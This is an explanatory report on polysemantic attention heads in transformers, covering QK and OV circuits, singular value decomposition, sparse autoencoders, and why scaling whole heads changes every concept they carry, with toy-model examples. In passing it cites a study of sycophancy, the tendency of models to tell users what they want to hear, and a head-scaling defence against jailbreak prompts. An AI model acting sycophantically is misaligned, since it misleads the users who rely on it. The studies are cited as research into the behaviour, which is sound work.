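# Polysemantic attention heads and the side effects of manipulating whole heads

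## What an attention head computes and when it counts as polysemantic

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's language models and many image models. It treats its input as a sequence of tokens (pieces of words or patches of a picture) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. Most of its components process each token separately, but attention heads carry information from one token's vector to another's. GPT-2 Small, an old and widely studied OpenAI model, has 144 attention heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers.

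Some attention heads seem to have one function, but many others seem to have several unrelated ones. Such a head is called polysemantic, a term linguists use for a word with several meanings. An easy way to change a model's behaviour is to find a head that seems to carry some concept and amplify, weaken or remove that head. If the head also carries a second concept, that concept may change too. To tell when this happens, we need to know what a head computes.

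### Routing and content

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard description of what an attention head computes. The vector at each token position starts as an embedding of the token, and every layer adds its output to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. The stream is a shared channel that does no processing itself. Whatever one layer adds stays there for later layers to use, unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative.

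Write xᵢ for the residual stream at position i as it enters a layer. Here xᵢ is a row vector, so matrices act on it from the right. A head has four weight matrices, called query, key, value and output, and they do their work in pairs. In the row-vector form that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, set out, the pairs are

W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_OV = W_V W_O.

The QK matrix determines how much the head reads from each position. For a token at position i and a candidate source at position j, the head computes the score xᵢ W_QK xⱼᵀ and divides it by the square root of d_head, the head's internal dimension. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores for position i and divides each exponential by their sum. The resulting attention weights Aᵢⱼ are positive and sum to one over j. In a language model, a mask excludes tokens after position i.

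The OV matrix settles the content, meaning what the head takes from the source tokens and in what form it adds this to the residual stream at i. The head's output at position i is

hᵢ = (Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ) W_OV.

The head averages the source vectors, weighted by attention, and multiplies the result by the OV matrix (some papers write VO). The equation omits the bias terms and the normalisation step before each layer. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) folds the biases into the matrices by appending a constant 1 to every input vector. Most analyses absorb the normalisation into the neighbouring weights, except for a scale factor that varies with the input.

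Textbooks usually describe a layer as stacking the results of all its heads and multiplying the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own block of that matrix and adding up the outputs. The heads in a layer are therefore independent terms in a sum, so deleting one leaves the outputs of the others in that layer unchanged, though later layers receive a different input.

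Routing and content can also be separated from each other. If we run the model once, record every attention weight, and run it again with those attention weights fixed, each head in the second run is a linear function of the vectors it receives, because all of a head's non-linearity is in the routing.

Elhage and colleagues found in very small models that this separation causes errors when one head handles several phrases. Suppose a single head raises the probability of both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". The QK matrix links "keep" to "in" and "at", and the OV matrix links "keep" to "mind" and "bay". The head cannot link "in" to "mind" specifically, so it must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely.

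### Features, ablation and sparse autoencoders

A concept here is something a person can name, such as the colour red, the past tense, or the fact that a sentence is a question. A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for something the model represents. If a unit vector f is the feature for "question", the dot product of xᵢ with f measures how strongly the model represents "question" at position i. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is a working assumption that has been useful, but networks may represent some things in other ways.

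The basic test of whether a model depends on a head is ablation, which means removing the head and measuring what gets worse. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes two versions. Zero ablation sets the head's output hᵢ to zero, which is the same as scaling it by a factor α = 0. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a dataset. Mean ablation is gentler because the head may never output exactly zero in normal operation, so some of the damage from zero ablation may come from giving later layers an unusual input. Both versions can mislead when two heads do the same work, because removing either one alone changes little and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

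A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on attention layers. Their input is a vector z that stacks, for all heads in a layer, the averaged source vectors after multiplication by W_V and before multiplication by W_O. The SAE approximates it as

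z ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b,

where each dₖ is a fixed direction, each aₖ is zero or positive and gives the strength of that direction on the present input, and b is a constant. Training pushes most of the aₖ to zero. In GPT-2 Small between 3 and 21 of them were active on average, depending on the layer. The hope is that each dₖ stands for one thing a person can recognise, and for most of the directions that Kissane and colleagues sampled, it did. The fit is imperfect, however. When they put the approximation in place of the real activations, the model kept between 76 and 99 per cent of the performance that it loses when the layer's output is zero.

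Because z stacks the outputs of the heads, each dₖ divides into one slice per head. The norm of a head's slice, relative to the others, roughly measures how responsible that head is for the feature.

### Singular value decomposition

An SAE needs data and training. There is also a way to take a head apart from its weights alone. The OV matrix is large, with d_model rows and d_model columns, where d_model is the length of xᵢ. But it is the product of two much narrower matrices, so its rank is at most d_head, often 64 or 128. Singular value decomposition rewrites it as a sum of that many simple pieces:

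W_OV = σ₁ u₁ᵀv₁ + σ₂ u₂ᵀv₂ + … + σᵣ uᵣᵀvᵣ.

The uₖ are row vectors of length one at right angles to each other, and so are the vₖ. The singular values σₖ are never negative, and by convention the largest comes first. If a vector x enters, what comes out is

x W_OV = σ₁ (x·u₁) v₁ + σ₂ (x·u₂) v₂ + … + σᵣ (x·uᵣ) vᵣ.

Each piece measures how much of x lies along uₖ, multiplies that amount by σₖ, and adds the result along vₖ. So uₖ is a direction the head reads from, vₖ is the direction it writes to, and σₖ is the strength of the link between them. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) interprets the pieces this way in CLIP, a model that places images and text in one shared space. Each head in the version studied has 64 pieces. From here on, this report calls each read-and-write pair a "singular direction".

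A two-dimensional case shows the arithmetic. Let the OV matrix have the rows (6, 4) and (8, −3). Its decomposition is

- σ₁ = 10, with u₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and v₁ = (1, 0);
- σ₂ = 5, with u₂ = (0.8, −0.6) and v₂ = (0, 1).

Suppose the head gives attention weight 0.75 to a token whose vector is (1, 0) and 0.25 to a token whose vector is (0, 1). The weighted average is (0.75, 0.25). Its component along u₁ is 0.65, so the head writes 6.5 along v₁. Its component along u₂ is 0.45, so the head writes 2.25 along v₂. The output is (6.5, 2.25), the same as multiplying (0.75, 0.25) by the matrix directly.

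A large singular value does not guarantee a large effect, because the contribution also depends on the attention weights and on how much of the input lies along uₖ, as Gentile and colleagues note. The pieces of the decomposition also need not be meaningful. Ahmad and colleagues write only that each piece can "in principle" support a distinct subfunction, and every matrix has such a decomposition, even a random one. In the example, the head reads a concept whose feature is the direction (1, 0) through both pairs, writing 6 along v₁ and 4 along v₂, so the concept belongs to neither pair. We have to examine trained heads to find out whether they keep their concepts in separate pairs.

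### Three things "polysemantic" can mean

Kissane and colleagues call a head polysemantic when it has multiple unrelated roles. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic paper that introduces a tool for browsing what heads do, applies the word in nearly the same way, to a single head with several unrelated behaviours. Both definitions are ambiguous because a "role" or "behaviour" can refer to the routing, to the content, or to something outside the head, so a head can have several roles in one sense and only one in another.

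A head may attend in unrelated situations, for instance from the second half of a split word to the first half, and from one line break to the previous one. Maps of the attention weights show this directly, at least in early layers, where they are easiest to read. But variety in the maps is weak evidence of variety in what the head does. An induction head, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it. Luger and colleagues describe one that matches rhymes as well as repeated words, so from "gleam" it attends to the line break that followed "dream". This loose matching happens entirely in the QK matrix, and the head then copies the attended token just as it does for a repeated word.

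A head can move several kinds of information while its attention pattern stays the same. For example, a head that always attended to the previous token could still move that token's grammatical number, topic and language, each along a different direction of the OV matrix, and its attention map would show only one pattern. Elhage and colleagues mention real heads that come near this, which copy a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words and so help the model choose pronouns and verb forms. Those three features are related, though, so one might instead say that the head handles agreement.

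In the remaining sense, a head is polysemantic if it has different functions in different tasks. The evidence is usually that ablating the head hurts performance on two tasks with no evident connection. Kissane and colleagues used ablation this way to check what their SAEs suggested about a head in GPT-2 Small that is involved in both copying digits and completing web addresses. Such a result is weak evidence on its own, because several tasks can depend on one function. *Copy Suppression* describes an example of this in another head in the same layer of GPT-2 Small. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, this head suppresses the prediction. That appears to be its one main role across the whole training distribution, and it explains why studies of several narrow tasks had each found heads that systematically favoured the wrong answer.

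The same question applies to a result in machine translation. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports "general-purpose" heads that help with different relations between tokens, language directions and linguistic phenomena. It suggests that the vectors these heads add to the residual stream share some component that is useful in all these cases. If so, the heads may be less polysemantic than the list of tasks implies. The paper leaves the question for future work.

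### Polysemanticity without superposition

Polysemanticity is the observation that a unit does several unrelated things, and superposition is one explanation for it, though people often conflate the two. A model in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so it must give them directions that are not quite at right angles. Each feature then interferes a little with others, but this does little harm because few features are active at once.

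A head can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose that, in the two-dimensional matrix above, u₁ is the feature for "French" and u₂ is the feature for "plural". The head reads u₁ and writes along v₁, and it reads u₂ and writes along v₂. Because v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular, a later layer can read either of these unrelated concepts without interference from the other. This is not possible with three concepts, because a plane has room for only two mutually perpendicular directions, but a head of rank 64 has room for 64.

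Luger and colleagues make this argument by contrasting heads with neurons, the single units of a transformer's other layers. A neuron writes along only one direction, so if it responds to two concepts, later layers need other neurons to tell which is present. They say this is superposition by definition. That doesn't seem to follow if superposition means having more features than dimensions. Two neurons that respond to the same two features in different proportions carry two features in two dimensions, and a linear map can recover both. This objection doesn't affect their claim about heads, which requires only that a head can write in many directions.

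If a head's features are perpendicular, it is possible to edit one concept without affecting the rest, but one must first find the directions that separate them. If the features are in superposition inside the head, some overlap remains whichever directions one picks, so editing one concept can also affect others. A function may also be spread over several heads, which is called attention superposition. No single head then computes the function alone, so looking inside one head is not enough.

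### How broadly to describe a function

Whether a head counts as polysemantic depends on how its functions are described. In GPT-2 Small, the ten SAE features most attributable to head 10 in layer 5 all look like context features. Each one responds to a certain kind of text and raises the probability of words that suit it. Some of these contexts are unrelated to each other, so the head is polysemantic if responding to each context is a separate function, but not if responding to context in general is a single function.

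Both descriptions are valid. Any head is monosemantic if its function is described broadly enough, for example as "moves information between tokens". A narrow enough description makes any head polysemantic, since a head that copies names copies both Mary and John. The definitions above depend on the word "unrelated" but give no measure of relatedness, so any figure for the share of heads that are polysemantic depends partly on how strict the person counting was.

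Luger and colleagues think one head is probably monosemantic, but they don't say so outright, partly because they have no description of it precise enough to test. With such a description, they could go through every example and notice the exceptions. For heads that do look polysemantic, they propose a more direct test. It involves finding weights for several separate heads, each with one of the behaviours, and checking that together they reproduce the original head's output. They would like to see someone do this for even one head.

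The number of functions a head has matters less for manipulation. Doubling the context head's output to strengthen one context also doubles whatever the head writes about the others, whether it has one function or ten.

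## Why scaling a whole head changes every concept it carries

The simplest way to manipulate a head is to multiply its output by one number, α, before it joins the residual stream. Setting α = 0 is zero ablation, α = −1 inverts the output, and α = 5 makes it five times as strong. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) made an image-captioning model mention colours less often with α = −1 and more often with α = 5.

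Let z be the attention-weighted average of the source vectors at one position, Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ. (This is not the stacked vector that sparse autoencoders rewrite, which also goes by z.) As before, singular value decomposition splits the head's output h = z W_OV into terms σₖ (z·uₖ) vₖ. Scaling replaces h with αh, so the intervention adds the difference to the residual stream:

αh − h = (α − 1) [σ₁ (z·u₁) v₁ + σ₂ (z·u₂) v₂ + … + σᵣ (z·uᵣ) vᵣ].

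The factor (α − 1) multiplies every term. If we multiply only the first singular value by α, the change is

(α − 1) σ₁ (z·u₁) v₁,

and the other terms stay as they were.

Scaling a head's output h by α changes its contribution to every feature in the same proportion. For any feature f, the contribution goes from f·h to α(f·h), whether or not f is one of the head's singular directions. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) shows the same thing with a simpler split. For a concept with unit direction v, the head transmits λsⱼv from token j plus a remainder, where sⱼ is how strongly the token expresses the concept and λ is how strongly the head writes it. The remainder contains whatever the head does with all other directions, so scaling the head because λ is large also scales the remainder.

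The choice of α doesn't affect how selective the edit is. If f₁ is the feature we want to change and f₂ is one we want to leave alone, the ratio of the unwanted change to the wanted one is (f₂·h)/(f₁·h), which doesn't contain α. A milder factor shrinks both changes in the same proportion. Keeping the ratios fixed can be an advantage. In *AttentionSwitch* (2026), which scales heads to defend language models against jailbreak prompts, using a separate factor for each dimension led to more refusals of harmless requests than using one factor per head.

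### A head that carries colour and location

Suppose v₁ and v₂ are exactly a captioning model's features for colour and location, and one of its heads writes only along these two directions, with strength 3 along v₁ and strength 2 along v₂. These strengths are the products σₖ(z·uₖ), so they already account for the input.

| Intervention | Colour written | Location written | Change in colour | Change in location |
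|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole head, α = 5 | 15 | 10 | +12 | +8 |
| Whole head, α = 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −2 |
| Whole head, α = −1 | −3 | −2 | −6 | −4 |
| Only σ₁ multiplied by 5 | 15 | 2 | +12 | 0 |

Inverting the head changes the residual stream twice as much as removing it. It also leaves a value of −3 along the colour feature, which may not have the same effect on later layers as "no colour". Such a value may never have occurred in training.

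The last row has no side effect only because we assumed that the location feature is exactly v₂. Suppose instead that f, the location feature that later layers use, has cosine 0.3 with v₁. Then adding 12 along v₁ adds 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 along f. If the rest of f lies along v₂, its cosine with v₂ is about 0.95, and the head originally wrote about 2.8 along f. Scaling the whole head by 5 adds 11.2 to that, while multiplying σ₁ alone adds 3.6. Changing only σ₁ therefore removes about two thirds of the side effect, but the head's location signal still more than doubles.

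Someone who knows f can remove this leak by adding 12(v₁ − 0.3f) instead of 12v₁. This leaves the component along f unchanged and keeps 91 per cent of the change along v₁. It works for one known feature, but not for every feature at once if the head's features are in superposition.

Overlap on the reading side causes a different error. If the location feature in the input has cosine 0.3 with u₁, a picture with strong location information makes the head write some colour even when the picture has none, and multiplying σ₁ by 5 amplifies this false signal too.

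*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) gives some theoretical reason to expect that the singular vectors of the matrix that sets attention will match concepts imperfectly. Singular vectors are exactly perpendicular, but the concepts a head has to recognise are probably only nearly so. Each concept is then more likely to be a combination of a few singular vectors than to match one. Using nearly perpendicular directions would let a head recognise more concepts than it has singular vectors.

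### When scaling a whole head is harmless

If a head is monosemantic, all its terms serve one concept, and the experimenter wants to change them together. Scaling the whole head may work better than editing one singular direction, because the concept may be spread over several directions.

A polysemantic head behaves like a monosemantic one on inputs that lack its other concepts. In the example, if z·u₂ = 0, the location term is zero at any α. Location information on a patch that the head doesn't attend to never enters z, so it doesn't contribute to this term either. An experimenter who tests a colour edit only on pictures of plain objects against white backgrounds could therefore see no side effect and wrongly conclude that the head carries only colour.

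An intervention usually stays on for every token, and the head's other concepts are likely to come up at some point in a long text. Basile and colleagues suggest rescaling heads only at certain positions, for instance over the image patches but not the text. That would help if the concepts that should stay unchanged occur at other positions.

Even when the other concepts are absent, scaling a head can amplify a constant vector that doesn't depend on the input. In models with bias terms, a head adds this vector at every position, because its attention weights sum to one. Setting α = 5 adds four more copies of it. Scaling only the difference between the head's output and its average output avoids this.

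Scaling is also harmless if later layers don't use the other concepts. The head may write location along v₂, but if nothing after it depends on that direction, the extra 8 units have no effect. Finding no trace of location in the unedited model's behaviour doesn't show that this is the case, because another head may be cancelling the first one's output. Suppose a second head writes −2 along v₂ whenever the first writes +2, so that their contributions sum to zero. Multiplying the first head by 5 changes the sum to 10 − 2 = 8.

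A trained transformer can use one head for several concepts, even when those concepts are independent in the data and perpendicular in the residual stream. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a 2026 ICML paper, examines transformers trained on synthetic sequences in which several factors evolve independently. Each factor had its own perpendicular subspace in the residual stream, but some heads contributed to more than one subspace. The task constrained only the sum of the heads' outputs, so the contributions to each factor could be split among heads in different ways.

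### Normalisation changes everything else

So far we have counted only what an edit adds to the residual stream, but layers receive a rescaled version of the stream. Before each layer, and again before the final output, most transformers divide the stream vector at each position by a number proportional to its length. (LayerNorm, an older variant, first subtracts the average of the vector's entries, and the newer RMSNorm skips this step.) Most analyses of heads set aside this input-dependent scale factor. When one component of the stream grows, the division makes all the others smaller.

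If the part of the stream perpendicular to v₁ has length 36, multiplying only σ₁ by 5 increases the length of the whole stream from √(3² + 36²) ≈ 36.1 to √(15² + 36²) = 39. Everything perpendicular to v₁, including location, then reaches the next layer about 7 per cent weaker, though the edit did not change it directly. Colour arrives 4.6 times as strong as before instead of 5 times.

At larger factors, colour dominates the rest. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) proves a related limit for steering, which adds a multiple α of a fixed vector to the residual stream. Because of normalisation, the total that later layers add in response stays bounded however large α is. Raising an already large α therefore does not produce proportionally more of the target concept downstream, but it does keep shrinking everything else.

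How soon this happens depends on the size of the head's output relative to the residual stream. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) points out that the norm of the residual stream varies considerably with depth and between model families, so a fixed steering strength can be negligible in one layer or model and overwhelming in another. Multiplying a head's output by a factor avoids part of this problem, because the change is proportional to that output. But the same factor of five can still leave one head's output small relative to the stream while making another's large.

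Removing a head has effects of this kind too. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derived what it does to the logit, the score a language model gives to a possible next token. A head's direct effect (DE) is the part of the score that comes straight from its output, without passing through later layers. If S and S′ are the normalisation factors before and after an edit, and no later layer responds, the change in the logit is

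(S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE.

The second term is the change we would expect from the edit, slightly rescaled. The first term rescales the whole existing logit, including the contributions of unedited heads. Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then subtracts 0.51, but normalisation adds 0.30, so the logit falls by only 0.21.

Rushing and Nanda studied one head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, on the 2 per cent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. S/S′ was above 1 on 91 per cent of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, and on all of them when they set the output to zero. They think this is probably because a head's output often points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the vector. Across many layers, normalisation compensated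 for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as only a rough indication. The formula also applies to amplification. Amplifying such a head lengthens the vector, so the first term shrinks the existing scores.

Some models, such as Gemma 2 (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2025, *DISCO*), also normalise the combined output of each attention layer before adding it to the stream. The heads in such a layer are no longer independent terms in a sum. Amplifying one reduces what its neighbours contribute, and multiplying all of them by the same positive factor changes almost nothing.

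### Later layers do not respond in proportion

The neurons in later layers are non-linear. Suppose one of them is inactive until the location signal exceeds 5. With α = 2, the head writes 4 along the location feature and the neuron stays inactive. With α = 5, the head writes 10 and the neuron activates, adding its usual output, which may have nothing to do with colour or location. So a side effect that is absent at one value of α can appear suddenly at another. The effects of the separate terms roughly add up for very small changes, but scaling by 5 or −1 isn't a small change.

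Rushing and Nanda also found neurons that partly cancel what a head has written. If a head adds 1 to a token's score and such a neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head lowers the score by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the final layer made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect on more than 40 per cent of the tokens that head affected most. Different neurons do this on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most active in this role on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined. The same edit can therefore have different effects on different prompts, even when the head writes the same thing.

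Later heads can also compensate, which is another reason effects are non-additive. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing three name-copying heads in GPT-2 Small together with their eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate removals.

### Edits to the QK matrix do not add up

Scaling a head's output leaves its own attention weights unchanged. One could instead edit the QK matrix, for example to make the head attend more to brightly coloured patches. The effect of such an edit passes through the softmax.

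Torop and colleagues worked out what happens when one adds a fixed vector to a head's values, queries or keys, the vectors that the head computes from each token with W_V, W_Q and W_K. Adding a vector to the values simply adds it to the head's output (before W_O). Adding a vector to all the keys does nothing, because it raises every score for a given query by the same amount and the softmax cancels that. Adding αq to the queries multiplies the ratio between the attention weights on tokens i and j by

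exp(α q·(kᵢ − kⱼ)/√d_head),

where kᵢ and kⱼ are the keys of the two tokens. The ratio thus changes exponentially with α.

Suppose a head divides its attention equally between patches A and B. One edit raises A's score by 1.1, which makes the ratio of A's weight to B's 3 to 1 and gives A a weight of 0.75. A second edit, along a different singular direction of the QK matrix, would have the same effect on its own. Together they make the ratio 9 to 1 and give A a weight of 0.90. The combined increase is 0.40, less than the 0.50 obtained by adding their separate effects.

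A change in routing is also hard to confine to one concept. Suppose patch A would add 4 to colour if it had all the attention, and patch B would add 4 to location if it had all the attention instead. The weights must sum to one, so raising A's weight from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers B's to 0.25. Colour then rises from 2 to 3, and location falls from 2 to 1. Every term in the OV sum depends on z, so editing one singular direction of the QK matrix can change them all.

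Ahmad and colleagues had to allow for this when they gave each singular direction its own mask, a number between 0 and 1 that scales it. They kept a second term for the OV matrix containing what the mask removed, but dropped the corresponding term for the QK matrix because two sets of similarity scores inside one softmax would interfere with each other.

Editing only a head's output postpones the problem, because heads in later layers compute their queries and keys from the altered stream.

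### Average relevance to one concept is not enough

Experimenters usually choose which heads to scale by measuring how relevant each one is to the target concept. Basile and colleagues start from the vectors the model uses to score the concept's words at its output. They measure the share of variance in each head's output over a dataset that a combination of these vectors can explain, then edit the heads with the largest shares. This finds heads that carry the concept, but it doesn't exclude heads that also carry other concepts, because the score doesn't measure what makes up the rest of the variance.

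In the colour and location example, suppose the strengths of colour and location vary independently across pictures, with standard deviations of 3 and 2. The variances are 9 and 4, so colour explains 69 per cent of the total. The head could easily be the top head for colour, but scaling it would still change location.

Rare functions are even easier to miss. Suppose the head writes location with strength 10 on one picture in a hundred and not at all on the others. The variance from location is then about 1, and colour explains 90 per cent of the total. Setting α = 5 still adds 40 units of location on that one picture. A dataset average understates this effect because it weights a function by how often the head performs it, whereas the harm depends on what the head writes on a given input.

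Basile and colleagues compared their chosen heads with randomly chosen ones, and the results are good evidence that their heads matter more for the target concept than other heads do. But a head with two functions would pass the same test, so the comparison doesn't rule out side effects on other concepts. They list the reliance on rescaling or inverting whole heads as a limitation of their method.

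One could instead look for heads that score high on the target and low on everything else, but that requires a list of everything else, and such heads may not exist. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) examines three forms of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. The three forms relied on largely the same heads, and two had no head specific to them. One of those two had the most compact representation of the three in the residual stream, so a behaviour can have a few clear directions of its own even when no head is specific to it.

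Sharing on this scale may not be typical. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares the circuits for pairs of tasks, where a circuit is the set of components that matter most for a task. The components two tasks shared were mostly layers of neurons, while attention heads were mostly in only one task's circuit. This suggests that the most important heads for one task are often not among the most important for another. But a head outside a task's circuit can still contribute a little to the task, and multiplying the head by five also multiplies that small contribution by five.

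## Toy models in which functions share heads

Nobody has a list of the functions that heads perform in a real language model. As *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* points out, a head that makes no sense may be polysemantic or one part of a function spread over several heads, or the analyst may have divided up the functions wrongly. A toy model, which is a very small network trained on artificial data, avoids this problem because the experimenter wrote the rules behind the data and can look for each rule in the heads.

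### Rules that one head cannot follow

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* describes one-layer transformers trained on random token sequences in which certain skip-trigrams appeared more often than chance. A skip-trigram is a rule of the form "A … B → C", meaning that if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, C is likely to come next.

The rules 0 … 1 → 4 and 0 … 2 → 5 conflict in the same way as "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", because a head that attends back to the 0 raises the logits of both 4 and 5, whether the current token is 1 or 2. Anthropic calls such rules OV-incoherent.

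One might hope that the head could get around this by also attending to the current token, which does differ between the two cases. Let v₀ be what the head writes when all its attention is on the 0, and let n be what it writes when the context contains no 0. If we insert a 0, the softmax gives it some weight a and shrinks all the other weights by the same factor, 1 − a. The head then writes

a v₀ + (1 − a) n.

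If nothing else in the model affects the prediction, n must not favour any token, because the next token is random when there is no 0. That leaves a v₀, which favours the same token after 1 as after 2. A single head can therefore get both rules right only by making errors when there is no 0.

When the data contained more rules of this kind than a model had heads, the trained model spread each rule over at least two heads. Anthropic called this attention head superposition, by analogy with feature superposition, and warned that studying a head in isolation can be misleading.

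### Two heads that follow both rules

Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) gave an algorithm by which two heads can follow a large number of these rules without error. Head A always attends to the current token and predicts as if a 0 had appeared. Head B attends to the 0 if there is one and otherwise to the current token. It writes nothing when it attends to the 0, and it writes the negative of head A's output when it attends to the current token. If we give each output a strength of 6, the four possible cases are:

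| Context | Head A writes | Head B attends to | Head B writes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 … 1 | +6 on 4 | 0 | nothing | +6 on 4 |
| 0 … 2 | +6 on 5 | 0 | nothing | +6 on 5 |
| 1, no 0 | +6 on 4 | 1 | −6 on 4 | 0 |
| 2, no 0 | +6 on 5 | 2 | −6 on 5 | 0 |

An experimenter who looks only at contexts with a 0 will see head B write nothing and may conclude that it is irrelevant. Removing head B does no harm in those contexts, but without it the model predicts 4 after every 1, even when no 0 came before.

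Scaling has similar problems. Doubling head A strengthens both rules where they apply. Where they don't apply, it leaves 12 − 6 = 6, a false prediction as strong as the original correct one. Doubling both heads avoids the false predictions but still strengthens both rules. To change only the first rule, we would have to edit just the part of head A that reads 1 and writes 4, and make the matching edit to part of head B.

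Anthropic reports that when models learn this task from data, each head implements a subset of the skip-trigrams instead of specializing in one of these two roles.

The two-head algorithm also left Anthropic uncertain whether "attention head superposition" was the best description, at least in the strict sense of features as directions in activation space. The model seemed to have more functions than heads only because Anthropic had counted every skip-trigram as a function. If one instead counts two functions, "predict as if there was a 0" and "cancel that unless there was a 0", there is one for each head. The doubt seems justified, since superposition normally causes some interference and this algorithm is exact.

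### The gated attention block

One proposed remedy is to train a replacement for the attention layer in which each function has its own head. Luger and colleagues suggested a similar test for a polysemantic head, but this method replaces a whole layer. In the replacement, called a gated attention block, each head has a gate for every pair of positions. The gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's attention weight for that pair. Training rewards the block for reproducing the original layer's output and penalises it when several heads have open gates for the same pair. The block has more heads than the original layer, twice as many in the experiments.

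In one test, the original layer had four heads and learned five rules, from 0 … 1 → 6 to 0 … 5 → 10. Four of the rules each had their own head, and the fifth depended on all four heads. In the eight-head replacement, each rule had a single head.

This is encouraging, but the criterion was lenient. A head counted as encoding a rule if the model still ranked the right token highest no matter which of the other heads the experimenters removed. Head A in the table above would pass for both rules, even though without head B it makes false predictions whenever there is no 0. The experiments also lacked a thorough comparison with an ordinary eight-head layer, so the extra heads may account for some of the effect attributed to the gates. And a block that reproduces a layer's outputs may compute them differently than the layer does.

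### Sharing when one head would be enough

A single head cannot follow all the rules in the skip-trigram task, but a later toy model spread a function over two heads even though one could have performed it. Each sequence in the later model's task contains two signal tokens, drawn from 1 to 4, and ends with a 0. The model has to give the answer assigned to that pair, in either order. The current token is always 0, so the OV matrix's output no longer has to depend on where the head is attending from.

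One head with an internal dimension of at least four can solve this. It can split its attention between the two signals and let each one vote for every pair that contains it, and the correct pair then gets two votes. (Pairs such as 3 and 3 need a slightly larger vote.)

Models with two heads usually learned a different solution, even when each head was wide enough to perform the whole task alone. Each head had a fixed ranking of the signals and attended only to the highest-ranked one present. In one model, the first head's ranking from highest to lowest was 2, 3, 4, 1, and the second head's was the reverse.

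In the sequence 3 … 4 0, the first head attends to 3. It would have attended to a 2 if there had been one, so it rules out the pair (3, 2) and votes for (3, 1), (3, 3) and (3, 4). The second head attends to 4, which rules out a 1, so it votes for (4, 2), (4, 3) and (4, 4). Only the pair of 3 and 4 gets votes from both heads. Removing either head would leave three candidates.

So functions can share heads even without a shortage of heads. We also can't infer what a head contributes just from the token it attends to, because here the tokens it doesn't attend to matter too.

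### Five functions in two heads

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a toy model with more functions than heads. Five "true" heads define the target output, and the model must imitate all five with only two heads.

Let Aᵢ be the table of attention weights of the i-th true head and Wᵢ its OV matrix. For each true head the model learns a pair of numbers, mᵢ, which determines how much of Aᵢ and how much of Wᵢ goes into each of its two heads. If X is the matrix whose rows are the token vectors, multiplying everything out gives the combined output of the two heads as the sum, over all i and j from 1 to 5, of

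(mᵢ · mⱼ) Aᵢ X Wⱼ.

We want the terms with i = j. A term with i ≠ j applies the routing of one function to the content of another, and it has weight zero only if mᵢ and mⱼ are perpendicular. Five vectors in a plane can't all be perpendicular to each other. If they were evenly spaced around the unit circle, for example, neighbouring vectors would have a dot product of 0.31.

Anthropic plotted the learned vectors and found a regular geometry that strongly resembled that of its earlier toy models of feature superposition. The geometry tended to appear only when the OV matrices were sparse, meaning that most of their entries were zero. The formula suggests that sparsity keeps the interference tolerable because most of the unwanted terms are then zero on any given input.

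Scaling one of the two heads here would change every function whose mᵢ has a component in that head, possibly all five. The part of each function in the other head would stay unscaled. However, the set-up is artificial in an important respect, because the model receives the five attention patterns ready-made and may combine them with negative weights. A real head has to produce its pattern with a softmax, which allows only positive weights.

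### Independent computations in shared heads

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* studies transformers whose training data is produced by a combination of hidden processes, called factors. Some heads in these transformers served several independent factors. The transformers computed their own attention patterns, and the experimenters knew in advance exactly what those patterns had to achieve.

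*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) explains how such data work. In its experiments, five processes each emit a symbol at every step, three of them from a set of three symbols and two from a set of four. The model receives a single token, one of 3³ × 4² = 432, that stands for the combination, and nothing in the data indicates that a token has parts. To predict the next token well, the model has to track what can be inferred from earlier tokens about the hidden state of each process. Tracking all five jointly would take 242 dimensions, while tracking them separately takes 10. The trained transformers used about 10, with a separate subspace for each process, perpendicular to the others.

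*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* reports heads that served several processes, heads that specialised in one, and heads that worked together to serve one. Which of these happened depended on the number of heads, the course of training, and the spectrum of the data-generating process (the eigenvalues that govern how quickly the past's influence decays).

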